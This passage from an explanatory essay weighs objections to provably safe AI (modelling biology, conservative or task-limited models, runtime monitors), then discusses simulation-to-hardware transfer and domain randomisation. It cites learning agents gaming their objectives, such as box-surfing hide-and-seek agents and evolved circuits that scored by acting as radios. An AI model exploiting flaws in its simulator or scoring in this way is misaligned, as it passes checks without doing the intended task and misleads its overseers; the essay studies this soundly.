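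The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can write an adequate model of biology or society. Proving that a new molecule is harmless would require describing how it interacts with everything relevant in the human body, in people with different genes and illnesses, and proving that a published argument will not start a riot would require describing its readers. The evolved circuits make this objection more persuasive, because researchers failed to accurately simulate a circuit of only ten transistors even though they had it in front of them.

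One reply from defenders of the proposal is that the model can be conservative, covering a range of outcomes that includes the actual one without predicting which will occur. A model of the tank can allow for any amount of rain up to some maximum without forecasting the weather. This works where a cautious limit still permits useful actions. For a drug, a model that allowed for every possible reaction would have to include the patient's death, so we could not use it to prove any drug safe.

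Another reply is that the model only has to cover the task, as the heart model used to verify pacemakers does. For example, an AI that only adjusts the valves of a chemical plant needs only a model of the plant, if it can't affect the world in any other way. This may be the best use of the approach, but it leaves out the general-purpose assistants that worry many people most, since their text can influence almost anything.

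A third reply is to monitor the world and stop when the model fails, as Mitsch and Platzer do. This requires a safe way to stop. The tank's controller can close the inlet, and a car on an empty road can usually brake. An AI that has released a harmful organism or published instructions for making one has no such option, so a monitor would only detect that the model was wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI systems to help people write the models. That could make much larger models practical, but people would have to check models they had not written. An omission is harder to notice than an incorrect equation, and no proof based on the model would reveal what the model omits. The approach therefore looks much more promising for machines that people designed to be predictable than for living things or societies.

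### From simulation to hardware

Most robots that learn by trial and error train largely in simulation, without any such proof. Developers then move the trained policy to a real machine, which tests the simulator as well as the policy. Karl Sims's twitching swimmers and the box-surfing seekers would have failed this test.

Such failures are useful to the designers, but they do not produce a working robot. In 2019 OpenAI researchers trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, while a standard algorithm chose the turns. The real hand completed the task in 60% of trials when the cube needed 15 turns, but in only 20% when it needed 26. A small risk of failure on each turn accumulates, but the drop was larger than this alone would suggest. If each turn had independently succeeded 97% of the time, the hand would have completed 15 turns in 63% of trials and 26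 turns in 45%.

The hand was trained with domain randomisation, which varied the simulated physics, including friction and the size of the cube. The policy had to work across all the variations, so it could not depend on one exact value. The variations resemble Fulton and Platzer's candidate models, except that the policy has not been proved safe under any variation.

Randomisation discourages exploits that need precise conditions, but it doesn't remove a fault that every variation shares. For example, the seekers in hide-and-seek could still surf on the boxes however much a designer varied the friction and the weight of the boxes.

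Training on the real machine avoids the simulator's faults but lets the agent exploit anything in the room. It also still relies on the labelling function. Layzell's circuits were subject to real physics throughout, yet those that acted as radios still earned their scores because 20 readings were not enough to distinguish a received signal from a generated one.

Dharna and colleagues note that agents trained by reinforcement learning have already controlled the plasma in fusion reactors and managed data centres. Systems like these will depend partly on conditions that nobody has recorded. Repeated trials in the same place are poor at revealing such conditions, because the conditions are present every time. A radio that depends on nearby computers could pass a thousand tests beside them without revealing that dependence.

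Changing the surroundings is more informative. Layzell's team could have switched off the computers, moved the board to another room or replaced the transistors, and any circuit that stopped working would have depended on something they had not intended. A robotics team can likewise change the floor, the lighting or the battery, or use a different robot. The number of trials also matters, because a short test can easily miss a rare failure, but trials on a real robot are slow.
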